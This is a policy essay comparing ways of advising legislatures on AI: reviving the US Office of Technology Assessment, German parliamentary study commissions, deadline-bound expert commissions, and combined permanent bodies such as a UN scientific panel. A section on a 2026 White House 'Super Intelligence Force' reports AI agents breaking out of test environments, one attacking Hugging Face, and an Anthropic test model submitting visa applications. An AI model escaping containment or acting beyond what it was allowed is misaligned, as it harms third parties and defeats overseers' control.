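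Supporters of a revival answer that the GAO is a different sort of organisation. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican who sat on the OTA's board, argued in 1995 that the GAO's staff and traditions were those of an auditor. Only 4 per cent of its staff had doctorates, few of them in science or engineering, compared with 58 per cent at the OTA. Those figures are from long before the GAO created its technology team, so they are weak evidence of its expertise today. Grassley also pointed out that the GAO had no board of legislators, split equally between the parties, to oversee its studies, and that is still true.

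Money is the more pressing concern. In 2025, a House spending bill proposed cutting the GAO's budget by about half. The GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, warned that the agency would have to stop all technical assistance to Congress and spend less on its science and technology work. In May 2026, the House Appropriations Committee approved another bill for the legislative branch by 34 votes to 28, according to the Congressional Research Service. The committee's Democrats, who opposed the bill, say in their summary, *Legislative Branch*, that it would cut the GAO's funding and over 1,000 jobs.

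These proposals show that the GAO's technology team is vulnerable, but a separate office might not be safer, because Congress can cut the budget of either. Separate funding would prevent the GAO's managers from cutting technology work to protect their audits, but it would also give opponents a small, visible budget to target.

In *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, a paper from Harvard's Ash Center, Zach Graves and Daniel Schuman consider strengthening the GAO team, reviving the OTA, or doing both and giving each a different speciality. They favour doing both. Their proposal makes most sense if the GAO provides quick explainers and the revived OTA takes on long studies for which agreement between the parties matters. If both wrote similar reports on AI, the second budget would be hard to justify.

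### Attempts to revive the American office since 2025

Congress never repealed the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, so the OTA still exists in law and lacks only money. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million to begin rebuilding it. The House had included the same amount in a draft spending bill for 2020, but the Senate removed it, according to Duffany. Six million dollars is a little over a quarter of the old office's budget, without adjusting for inflation, and about what Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on lobbying in 2025. It would still probably pay for a bigger office than most European parliaments have.

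Another proposal would strengthen the GAO instead. In July 2026, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), set up by Congress, published a draft bill to give the GAO's technology team a basis in law. NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would provide $13.4 million a year for ten years, after which Congress would decide whether to renew it. The team would recruit specialists in AI and other fields and could give classified briefings. The draft still needed sponsors in both chambers, as did a companion, NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), which would create a science and technology adviser's office for Congress.

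On 29 October 2026, Rep. Mark Takano and four colleagues introduced a bill to revive the OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology (Office of Rep. Mark Takano, 2026). One of the four is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who also co-wrote a draft law on frontier models. His support matters because the earlier House bills attracted almost no Republicans. The 2019 version had 50 Democratic co-sponsors and one Republican, and the next two versions had 31 and 11 co-sponsors, all Democrats.

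The new bill would keep the old structure, in which a bipartisan board sets priorities and approves major studies, but it responds to some familiar complaints. Individual members could ask for technical help without the board's approval, and the office would have to answer within 14 calendar days. The board would have to balance major studies between the parties' requests as far as practicable and publish an annual count of requests by party. The office would publish its finished assessments and coordinate with the GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplication. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* describes these terms.

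The office could also borrow scientists and engineers from universities and companies for up to a year. This would bring in people with recent experience building AI models, but some of them would expect to return to the companies whose products they had assessed. The bill calls for measures to prevent or reduce conflicts of interest.

The bill does not specify any funding, and its sponsors introduced it with only about two months left for Congress to pass it, as FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* points out. If it fails, they will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers then, having won the November elections, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That should help a cause that Democrats have mostly led, but they also controlled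 both chambers in 2022, when an earlier version of the bill failed to advance.

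## The case for parliamentary study commissions

Reviving the OTA takes a majority in both chambers of Congress. A German study commission is easier to start, because a quarter of the Bundestag's members can require it to set one up. Legislators then study the subject with outside experts instead of waiting for analysts to report. Supporters argue that legislators understand a problem better once they have had to write about it with experts and political opponents, and that agreements between the parties can survive a change of government.

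### The German rules

The Bundestag introduced study commissions in 1969. *Enquete-Kommissionen* (2014), a chapter of the Bundestag's data handbook, gives the rule for them as of 2012. The Bundestag has since reissued its rules of procedure, effective 1 November 2025 (Bundesgesetzblatt).

Under the 2012 wording, each parliamentary group may send one legislator, or several if the Bundestag agrees. There should normally be no more than nine outside experts, and the groups divide these places by party strength only if they cannot agree on the names.

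The right to force a commission is meant for the opposition, but it helps only if opposition parties can together gather a quarter of the seats, and they may fall short if some refuse to work with each other. An opposition party can also get a commission by persuading other parties. In 1996 the Social Democrats (SPD), then in opposition, alone proposed a commission on sects and "psychogroups", and the Bundestag adopted their motion.

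A commission is supposed to report early enough for parliament to debate its findings before the term ends, but the debate can come later. A commission on protecting the atmosphere met 131 times between 1991 and October 1994, but the Bundestag did not debate its final report on energy until March 1995, after an election, and then only took note of it.

### The AI commission of 2018–2020

The Bundestag created its AI commission on 28 June 2018 to study AI's "social responsibility and economic, social and ecological potential", as its full title put it, and to draft recommendations for legislators. It had 19 members of the Bundestag and 19 experts, over twice the usual limit on experts. Andreas Steier, a Christian Democrat (CDU) member, writes in *Enquete-Kommission KI veröffentlicht Ergebnisse* that his work on the commission began in September 2018, so the members seem to have started only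 after the summer.

The task was so broad that the commission divided it among six project groups. The first three covered the economy, the state, and health. The next three covered work, education and research; mobility; and the media. The economy group met from February to September 2019, and the group on work from October 2019 to June 2020. The full commission kept the subjects that concerned all the groups, such as data and law, and also reviewed what other advisers had written, including Germany's Data Ethics Commission.

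Before finishing its work, the commission published short versions of three groups' preliminary results on 19 December 2019 (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, *Der Mehrwert von KI muss sozial sein*, 2019), and the Bundestag debated them the next day. The head of Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, wanted the government to start implementing the proposals at once, beginning with those on health (Bitkom, 2019). In March 2020 several members of the Bundestag made a similar demand in a written question to the government (Bundestag, *Drucksache 19/18234*, 2020), because they feared that decisions taken in the meantime might harm the public interest.

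The commission handed over its final report on 28 October 2020, after 94 meetings, including those of its groups. The report was about 800 pages long and contained 71 dissenting opinions and six replies to them. These figures come from Schröder and Röspel (2020), two members who published a selection of passages for trade unionists. Lothar Schröder, a former board member of the services union ver.di, was one of the experts, and René Röspel led the SPD's members. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020), Röspel said that over the two years the members had debated, analysed and sometimes argued.

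### What the commission recommended

The commission wanted Germany to press for a common EU strategy on risk, with certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments among the possible tools. But it warned against treating all AI systems as suspect. It said that only high-risk applications should face special requirements, and that the transparency required of a system should depend on how critical it was in a particular use.

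The group on work wanted employees and their representatives to have a say from the moment a company defines the purpose of an AI system, and as the system develops. In its summary, which the Bundestag published in September 2020, the group also said that people should continue to make decisions about staff. The group had little experience to learn from, since only 6 per cent of German companies were using AI that year, and it found too few studies of how they used it to draw general lessons.

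The economy group proposed "regulatory sandboxes", places such as a hospital or a stretch of motorway where researchers could test AI under lighter rules. It also wanted indicators to measure whether the government's AI strategy was working. The commission asked the state to consider making it a crime to deliberately identify people from anonymised data.

Some of the report's most careful reasoning concerns public administration. German courts must be able to review how an official used discretion, so they need to know the reasons for the decision. The commission concluded that a system whose reasoning nobody can inspect must not make discretionary decisions. If the software only advises an official, the commission thought the need for a specific law depended on how often officials follow the advice in practice, because the more often they do, the more the advice amounts to a decision about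 the citizen. The German Ethics Council took up the same problem in 2023, asking whether officials should have to justify following an algorithm.

The commission had little interest in very capable general systems. It wrote that no AI system came close to human abilities, that scientists disagreed about how close one could get, and that such a development was very unlikely in the short or medium term. It therefore concentrated on "weak" AI that was already in use or might realistically be within a few years.

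ChatGPT came out two years later, and the forecast looks much weaker now than it did in 2020. A commission can hardly avoid relying on forecasts, but this one also used its forecast to decide what to study, so its members had little reason to ask what the state should do if the forecast was wrong. The commission's method would be more useful than its findings to a government deciding about frontier AI.

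### North Rhine-Westphalia's commission

German state parliaments can set up study commissions too. In December 2024 the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia debated a motion for one called "Artificial Intelligence – For a Smart State in the Digitalised Society". The Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Plenarprotokoll 18/80* (2024) lists the CDU and the Free Democrats (FDP) as the motion's sponsors. The CDU was in government and the FDP in opposition, so the inquiry had support on both sides from the beginning.

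In practice, the commission's remit is wider than public administration, the subject its title suggests. It has taken evidence on work and training, media and AI skills in education, and both start-ups and established industry. These subjects suit a state parliament, which has a large say over schools and can fund local companies. It has much less influence over the developers of frontier models, whose obligations in Germany come mainly from EU law.

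Before a hearing, the commission sends experts a list of questions. For the September 2025 hearing on education, the Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen first asked about strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and risks, to get a balanced and complete picture, and then about details such as which skills schools should teach first. The FernUniversität in Hagen, Germany's state distance-learning university, answered all 15 questions in writing in its *Stellungnahme zum Thema „Bildung“*, grouping similar ones together. Another witness, Muuß-Merholz (2025), disclosed in *Anhörung der Enquetekommission IV* that an AI tool had summarised and polished his spoken remarks.

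The state's trade union federation, DGB NRW, submitted *Stellungnahme DGB Bezirk NRW* for the hearing on industry in January 2026. The federation thought AI could preserve the knowledge of experienced workers about to retire, but it did not want the state to support start-ups whose software monitors employees or helps decide whom to dismiss. It also expected venture capital to put pressure on working conditions, though it admitted that only case studies had examined this so far.

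### What legislators gain

The best argument for having legislators on the commission is that they have to agree on a text with an engineer, a union official and three rival parties. To do that, they need to know what each sentence means and why somebody objects to it, whereas they can read a briefing and forget it. The economy group of 2019 shows how this can work.

According to the group's summary, published by the Bundestag, its members began with very different views of AI. Some associated it with productivity and a better life, while others pointed to the harm digitalisation was already doing to jobs and social justice and expected AI to make it worse. Both sides could cite studies, so the group began by establishing the facts and agreeing on goals for 2030. It then considered what start-ups, medium-sized firms and large companies could each do. Most members eventually supported a common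 list of proposals, and footnotes recorded some of the remaining disputes. The SPD and the Greens, for example, rejected the claim that protecting personal data held the economy back.

This is the group's own account, and a common text might mean only that members found wording they could all accept. Even if they learned a great deal, they were 19 of the parliament's 709 members. Judging by Grunwald's turnover figures, many of their colleagues on the specialist committees would probably have left after the next election. A technology assessment office can still brief the newcomers after a commission has dissolved.

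The second argument is that agreement across parties lasts. Governments often drop their predecessors' projects, but a new government has less reason to drop something that its own party helped to design. In 1997, for example, the Bundestag's second commission on the East German dictatorship recommended a public foundation to study the dictatorship and its consequences. Several parties introduced a bill together, and the Bundestag passed it in April 1998. The foundation survived the change of government that autumn and still exists.

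But that commission had an advantage because it could recommend a specific institution that parliament could create with one law. The parties also agreed more about the East German dictatorship than they do about technology policy. The AI commission's report has 71 dissenting opinions, so it offers less common ground, although a later government could still use the parts that nobody opposed. A commission on frontier AI would probably agree more easily on a duty to report serious incidents than on whether to slow development.

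Hearings also put evidence on record. The public can read what the union federation and the university told North Rhine-Westphalia's commission, and a journalist can check later whether its report ignored them. The German Ethics Council's working groups, by contrast, draft their opinions in private. A public record is especially useful when companies give evidence, because a developer that plays down a risk before a parliament can expect somebody to quote it if things go wrong. But developers know this, so a commission without a right to their documents may get only careful answers.

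### Do the parties decide the findings?

The parties choose the experts, so they can choose people who already agree with them. The Bundestag lists each expert in the economy group under the parliamentary group that named them. Schröder, the union official, appears under the SPD. Such a commission might negotiate without discovering anything.

Schröder compared the final report with 21 demands that his union had made on AI and found full agreement on 15, partial agreement on four and none on two. Bitkom (2020), which represents the digital industry, also praised the report on the day of the handover, calling it a reference work of lasting value, though it rejected calls for a separate law on AI. Its praise counts against the idea that the union had captured the commission. The report may be a real compromise, or it may be general enough for each side to find what it wanted. Some of the union's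 demands, such as that AI should make work easier and better, were hardly controversial.

The parties' influence is at least visible. Anyone can see who named each expert and which members dissented, whereas a minister who appoints an expert commission can favour one side without saying so. Every parliamentary group also gets a seat, so the majority cannot exclude its critics. These are good defences of party influence when the question is what the parties would accept, but weaker ones for questions of fact, such as whether a safety test works, because the answer does not depend on how many seats a party holds. A commission could leave those questions to a technology assessment office and concentrate on how to respond to the findings.

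### Too much to cover

Schröder and Röspel, who helped write the final report, admitted that its 800 pages were almost impossible to take in, which was one reason for their shorter edition. Despite the report's length, some topics got too little attention. The group on work said the future of social security was too large a subject for the time it had, so it could only begin discussing it. In *Nicht besonders clever*, an article in the weekly *Jungle World*, Hoffmann (2020) found that the commission had no convincing answers on what AI means for journalism, although one of its six groups worked on the media.

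Study commissions are broad partly by design, since the Bundestag created them for subjects too large for a single committee. A health committee can read only the report's chapter on health. But the six groups mostly divided AI by where people use it. Like the four fields in the German Ethics Council's opinion, this division leaves little room to consider the decision to release a general-purpose model.

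Under the rules, whoever writes the motion defines the commission's task, so the motion can keep it narrow. A commission could study only the release of frontier models, or only who should pay when one causes serious harm. It would need fewer groups and could finish sooner. However, the parties would have to resist adding their favourite topics to the motion, which is often how they win each other's votes.

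### After the commission dissolves

The group on work seems to have foreseen that nobody would be left to follow up. It asked for another body to take up social security once the commission had finished, but it could not name that body or give it the task.

After an election, parliament can continue a commission's work by setting up a new one. The Bundestag did this in the 1990s for its inquiries into the East German dictatorship, demographic change and environmental protection. Later commissions can build on earlier ones. The AI commission's group on work relied on an earlier internet commission's 2013 description of the effects of digitalisation. But a new commission requires enough members of the new parliament to want one, and six or seven years between inquiries is a long time in AI.

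Former members can also press lawmakers to act on a commission's recommendations. Schröder and Röspel chose passages partly so that unions could quote them when lobbying lawmakers, and Röspel still had a seat in the Bundestag. But unions and industry associations promote only the recommendations they like, and this follow-up cannot make up for what a commission left out. Schröder found no agreement on two demands, one of which was protection for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to tell the public what a frontier AI company has kept secret.

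## The case for expert commissions with a deadline

An expert commission usually gets a narrow question and a deadline from a government or a statute. Study commissions tend to take on broader subjects, and the political parties divide up the seats. Supporters of expert commissions argue that politicians are ready to change course only for short periods, such as after a disaster or an election, and that advice is most useful if it arrives during one of them.

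### How the deadline is supposed to work

The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "policy window" for a period when people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable solution and the political mood favours action, all at once. Such a window may soon close. After an accident, there is often the political will to act but no proposal that ministers could put to a vote. A commission can produce one before that will fades.

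A commission can work quickly if its mandate is narrow. A group that only has to decide whether AI developers should report security breaches could finish in a few months, whereas the Bundestag's AI commission, which had a broader mandate, took two years.

The founders also look for members whom decision-makers already respect, such as former ministers, judges and well-known researchers, because a new group has no track record.

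A deadline pushes members to finish when they would rather wait for better evidence or hold out for better wording. It also lets officials plan a bill or a budget around the report, and makes a delay obvious.

Some commissions draft the legislation they recommend, so a sympathetic legislator can introduce it the same week the report is published. If a commission recommends only that developers be more open, a ministry still has to decide which developers, what they must disclose and what happens to those that refuse, and lobbyists can fight over each point again.

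The commission then dissolves. Supporters see this as an advantage because members who have no budget to defend or prospect of reappointment can risk displeasing the government that chose them.

### Three commissions that have finished

| | US National Security Commission on AI | German Data Ethics Commission | Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Congress, in a defence act | Federal government | Governor Gavin Newsom |
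| Task | Say what the country needs to do about AI for its security and defence | Propose ethical guidelines for algorithms, AI and data | Advise on how the state should govern frontier models |
| Members | 15, from companies, research and government | 16, mainly academics, with data protection, consumer and industry representatives | Three leaders from research institutions, helped by other researchers |
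| Duration | August 2018 to October 2021 | September 2018 to October 2019 | September 2024 to June 2025 |
| Main output | Final report with draft legislation | Report with 75 recommendations | Report with policy principles, no draft bill |

Congress let both parties and the administration appoint members of the National Security Commission. The senior Republican and the senior Democrat on each of six committees named one member each, and the defence and commerce secretaries named the other three. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chair. Several other members worked for large technology companies, so they had commercial interests in the subject.

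The commission sent Congress batches of recommendations during 2020, before its final report and in time for that year's defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so a commission on defence does not have to wait for a crisis to get its proposals into law. The final report, published in March 2021, ran to more than 700 pages and also included draft legislative text. It dealt mostly with how the United States could adopt AI faster and stay ahead of China, as the commission's mandate invited it to. It offered much less to legislators looking for rules on the release of frontier models.

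Germany's Data Ethics Commission started in the same month as the Bundestag's AI commission and reported a year earlier. The government had given it a list of questions and one year to answer them. Its chairs were Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor, and Christiane Woopen, a medical ethicist who had previously chaired the German Ethics Council. In October 2018, weeks after its first meeting, the commission advised the government on the national AI strategy, which the cabinet adopted that November.

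The deadline probably helped, but the two bodies also differed in other ways. The Data Ethics Commission had fewer than half as many members, and no legislators who had to protect their party's position. It also produced a five-level scale of potential harm that officials could turn into rules. Systems at the bottom would need no special regulation, those in the middle would face increasingly strict duties, and the state would ban some or all uses of those at the top.

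California's working group originated in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions. He announced that he had asked three experts to help the state find a better approach: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on the state's supreme court who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published a draft report in March 2025, invited comments and finished the report in June.

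Its report favoured making developers publish more about safety, protecting whistleblowers, creating an incident reporting system and legally protecting outside researchers who test models. It also advised against using training compute alone to decide which developers the rules should cover. The group took no position on any particular bill. It had less need to draft one because the senator behind the vetoed bill had already introduced another. A narrower law followed in September 2025. A commission can therefore leave out draft legislation if someone else is ready to write it.

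### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House's AI task force also began with a crisis. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed more breakouts, often weeks or months afterwards and sometimes only because independent researchers had discovered them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary one-page accord on safety controls and outside audits. Five days later he announced the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force after the term he has ordered federal agencies to use for all AI.

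Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. His deputies are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The vice president and the defence secretary are also members, according to the Hindustan Times, while David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government. The Force is a committee of senior officials, with far fewer independent experts than the German or Californian groups had. Unlike professors on an advisory panel, its leaders can give orders in their own departments.

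The Force has turned to the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for technical expertise. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted its charter and agreed to commission a report from the council. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the science advisers are to evaluate risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which can serve civilian and military ends; and "model control and accountability".

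The charter gives the Force 120 days, which would end on 12 February 2027 if the count began at that meeting. The Force's own report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of too much regulation. The reported charter also proposes examining whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their safeguards, a question narrow enough for a commission to settle in four months.

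The leaders have divided the work. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Clayton told CNBC that Michael runs a committee on reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure and Ferguson one on law enforcement. Sacks is to lead a risk study, and a separate group under Clayton and the national cyber director oversees the accord. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump also wants the Force to deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Consulting all of them properly before February will be difficult.

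### From warnings to incentives

In the week of the Force's first meeting, its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But the meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

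By the 12 November meeting, officials had changed their approach and recommended that agencies relax their policies on legal liability for cyber incidents, so that AI companies would be more willing to report serious ones. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that the limits on liability should last 12 months and might be extended, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. The Force also discussed how to persuade banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks.

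A practical reason for the change is that a company reporting a new breakout to the Force is reporting to a body whose vice chair, Ferguson, may take it to court. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Ferguson's agency is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, over agents that escaped from their test environments. Promising companies some protection could bring in more reports, but it would also weaken the threat meant to make them careful. An independent commission would have less of this problem, but it could not offer the protection either.

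The Justice Department has set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which it announced on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes it as the department's main point of contact with the White House group. The task force will coordinate prosecutions and civil cases that involve AI and advise on bills and regulations.

The Force has yet to deliver most of what it promised. Its main report is due in February, and the science advisers' risk report is also pending. Michael told the November meeting he was making progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, but the administration had announced no mandatory reporting by mid-November, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. The Force had not said whether it would propose any new rules. A 2015 law that protects companies when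 they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in early December, and Congress would have to renew it.

### Can a task force replace a law?

Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, says the Force lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer has asked whether it will lead to concrete protections or is a public relations exercise. Stan adds that it has no statutory authority and no budget. Trump created the Force, and he or his successor can end it. It can ask a developer for information, but a company that refuses breaks no law unless another statute applies.

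Clayton answers that the FTC and the Justice Department can enforce existing laws. They can act against a company that deceives its customers or breaks into somebody else's computers. They are less useful for prevention, because a developer could skip safety tests and incident reports if no statute required them, and face no penalty until something went wrong.

The Force might still recommend a statute. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects it to consider whether the government needs further powers from the president or Congress. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he predicts that Clayton will probably let the six companies form a self-regulatory organisation to set safety specifications. The model would be the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers and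 which Clayton oversaw when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nguyen thinks nobody would trust six companies to judge their own safety, so he wants companies that use frontier models, government laboratories and public interest groups to join. If the organisation rejected these additional members' advice, they could object publicly or appeal to a government overseer.

His plan would make self-regulation more credible, but the comparison with finance also supports the critics. The brokers' regulator can fine its members or expel them from the industry because federal securities law requires most brokerage firms to belong to it. An AI company could leave a voluntary body whenever the rules became inconvenient. The accord itself allows for legislation, but says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its commitments into law, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces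 AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes.

Congress may not wait for the Force. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, the bill on frontier models that she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents, require audits and disclosures when AI systems help to build new ones, and override state laws only where they are weaker. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House in January, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it because they want to keep the subject for themselves.

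As its critics say, the task force cannot do what a statute does, but neither can any other advisory body. This limit counts against the Force mainly if the administration uses it as a reason not to legislate. If the February report described the breakouts in detail and explained which reporting rules would have caught them earlier, it could help Trahan's bill, whether or not the Force intended that. But Trahan would first have to see the report, and the charter, as reported, names only Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as recipients.

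### Buying time

People still repeat a joke, attributed to the British prime minister Harold Wilson, that royal commissions take minutes and waste years. They suspect that a government under pressure appoints a commission to look busy. Ministers can then answer every demand for action by saying that it would be wrong to pre-empt the experts. By the time the report comes out, the public is angry about something else, and the minister who asked for it may have moved on.

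A commission can also deflect attention from a problem, even when its members work hard and in good faith. Its founders can ask about a part of the problem that embarrasses nobody, or appoint members who disagree so deeply that the report will recommend more research.

Supporters say that a deadline and a named recipient make it harder for a government to use a commission to delay action or to ignore its advice. A government that promises a report in 120 days gains four months at most, and journalists can check whether the report arrives on time. If the charter says who receives the report, that person cannot easily deny having seen it. The Data Ethics Commission and the California group both reported within about a year, which is quick for bodies of this kind.

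This defence works better against delay than against inaction, because the deadline binds the commission but does not oblige the recipient to do anything afterwards. Even a four-month delay can be politically useful. The Force's 120 days included the midterm elections of 3 November, in which AI had become a volatile issue, so the administration could tell voters that it was dealing with the problem without having to adopt any rules before the vote. The timing does not prove that this was the motive, since the summer's breakouts would have called for a response in any year.

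A commission can be useful even if a politician appoints it to deflect criticism. There was a good case that Newsom did this in California in September 2024, when he named respected experts just after vetoing an AI safety bill. The appointments made his veto easier to defend. But the experts reported while the legislature was working on the next bill, and their proposals were specific enough for it to use.

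Delay can be useful when a government understands a problem poorly, because a year of study may prevent a bad law that would take a decade to repeal. But the benefit depends on the commission's mandate linking the delay to a decision.

### Reading the mandate

A commission meant to inform a decision usually has an answerable question. For example, "Should the law require developers to report breaches?" can be answered yes or no, and a minister who gets a yes must either act on it or explain why not. A request to examine the opportunities and risks of AI doesn't commit anyone to anything. The Force has been given both kinds of question, so it could write a long report that covers opportunities in detail but barely addresses a duty to report.

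A commission's deadline should fall before the decision it is meant to inform. The National Security Commission sent proposals in time for the defence bill, and the Data Ethics Commission advised on the AI strategy before the cabinet adopted it. A commission that issues only a final report risks delivering it after the government has decided. For frontier AI, a mandate could require a short first report on the most urgent questions within weeks and leave the harder ones for later.

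Who receives the report also matters. A president can act on the advice at once, but can also shelve it. If the mandate requires the report to be published and sent to the legislature, the opposition can use any advice the government ignores. Setting a deadline for the government's response, as well as for the commission's report, would go further.

Some mandates favour a particular conclusion. The White House AI task force was meant to prevent "overregulation", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Any commission on AI should consider the drawbacks of regulation, but members who know which conclusion the founder prefers may hesitate to recommend a law even if the evidence supports one. An open mandate would ask them to compare the drawbacks of new rules with those of having none.

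Finally, the mandate should leave the government free to act while the commission works. When a commission serves to delay action, ministers tend to postpone bills and regulators tend to hold back until the experts have finished. The Force has not had that effect so far. The FTC was expected to send formal demands to the companies it is investigating within weeks of the October announcement, and the Force proposed the limits on liability three months before its report was due.

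## The case for combining temporary and permanent bodies

A government that creates a commission for one decision will often need advice on the next. Supporters of combining temporary and permanent bodies therefore see the choice between them as mostly a question of which comes first, or which does which job. A temporary body gets parties, companies and critics to agree while the public is paying attention, and a permanent body then keeps the knowledge behind the agreement up to date.

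### Two different jobs

Suppose a government wants AI companies to report security breaches. Somebody first has to decide which breaches count, how soon a company must report them and who may read the reports. A temporary commission suits these decisions because they are partly political bargains. Once the rule is law, somebody has to check every year whether companies are reporting what they should and whether new AI agents have caused incidents that the definition misses. That work needs a permanent body, with staff who read the reports as they come in and remember last year's.

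A single body could do the work of both the temporary and the permanent one, but it would have to take sides in the original bargain and later ask those who lost to trust its annual findings. Technology assessment offices avoid making recommendations for much the same reason.

The permanent body can also come first. An office that already follows AI can save a new commission months of reading, as the TAB could for a study commission in the Bundestag.

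Whichever body comes first has to hand over its evidence, its unresolved disagreements and ideally some of its staff. Otherwise the second will spend its first months repeating the first one's work. A commission's mandate could also require it to list the findings most likely to go out of date, so that its successor knows what to check first.

### The Stanford comparison

*AI in Criminal Justice* (Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of American institution that could serve as models for governing the use of AI by police, prosecutors and courts. Students wrote the paper in a Stanford Law School policy course that partnered with an AI task force at the Council on Criminal Justice, a non-profit policy group.

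The students used six criteria: how easily a government can set up the body, whether it has relevant expertise, how open it is to the public, how well it survives political change, how much it influences policy, and how quickly it responds to new technology.

| Model | Example | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal advisory committee | National Commission on Forensic Science | Quick to create, open, includes many interests | Few staff, sometimes short-lived |
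| Legislative agency | Government Accountability Office | Deep analysis, continuity | Slow, far from daily practice |
| Sentencing commission | US Sentencing Commission | Balances expertise, stability and openness | Narrow remit, harder to create |
| Congressional committee | House and Senate judiciary committees | Subcommittees start quickly; joint committees have more staff and continuity | Subcommittees depend on their leaders' priorities |

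No institutional model did well on all six criteria. Sentencing commissions, which write guidelines for punishing offenders, came closest. Their members represent different interests, and permanent researchers study what happens when courts apply the guidelines so that the commission can revise them. Astrachan and colleagues conclude that bodies overseeing AI should be permanent, with rapid procedures for new capabilities alongside slower audits.

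The comparison supports combining the features of temporary and permanent bodies in one body more than it supports creating two. A sentencing commission, for example, both negotiates and does research. None of the four models is a commission that works towards a single deadline and then dissolves, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether such a commission would make a good first step.

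Criminal justice also differs from frontier AI. Thousands of police departments and courts buy software from companies and need help judging it, and a sentencing commission can learn from sentences that courts have already imposed. A body advising on frontier models would have to track a few developers that keep much of their evidence private. It could not revise its guidance as a sentencing commission does unless those developers had to report what happened.

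### From the UN's advisory body to its scientific panel

The United Nations has replaced a temporary body on AI with a longer-lasting one. Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI for 12 months from 26 October 2023. It had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from over 2,000 nominations, and wrote its interim report in under two months, according to the UN's *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*.

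The final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), was a majority consensus, so no member had to endorse every point. The body found that 118 countries took part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Its first recommendation was an international scientific panel that any government could consult. The panel would publish an annual report, quarterly digests on how AI could help meet the UN's development goals, and extra reports when new risks emerged.

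UN member states agreed to create a panel that same month but took almost another year to settle the details. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 members who serve three years in a personal capacity. They must disclose conflicts of interest before appointment and throughout their term. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and the panel may not deal with military AI.

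The General Assembly gave the panel less to do than the advisory body had proposed. The panel must write one annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and may add thematic briefs, but the Assembly dropped the proposed quarterly digests. The advisory body had also wanted a new AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the panel. Instead, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to find staff "within existing resources". Governments, companies and foundations may donate money if they do so publicly.

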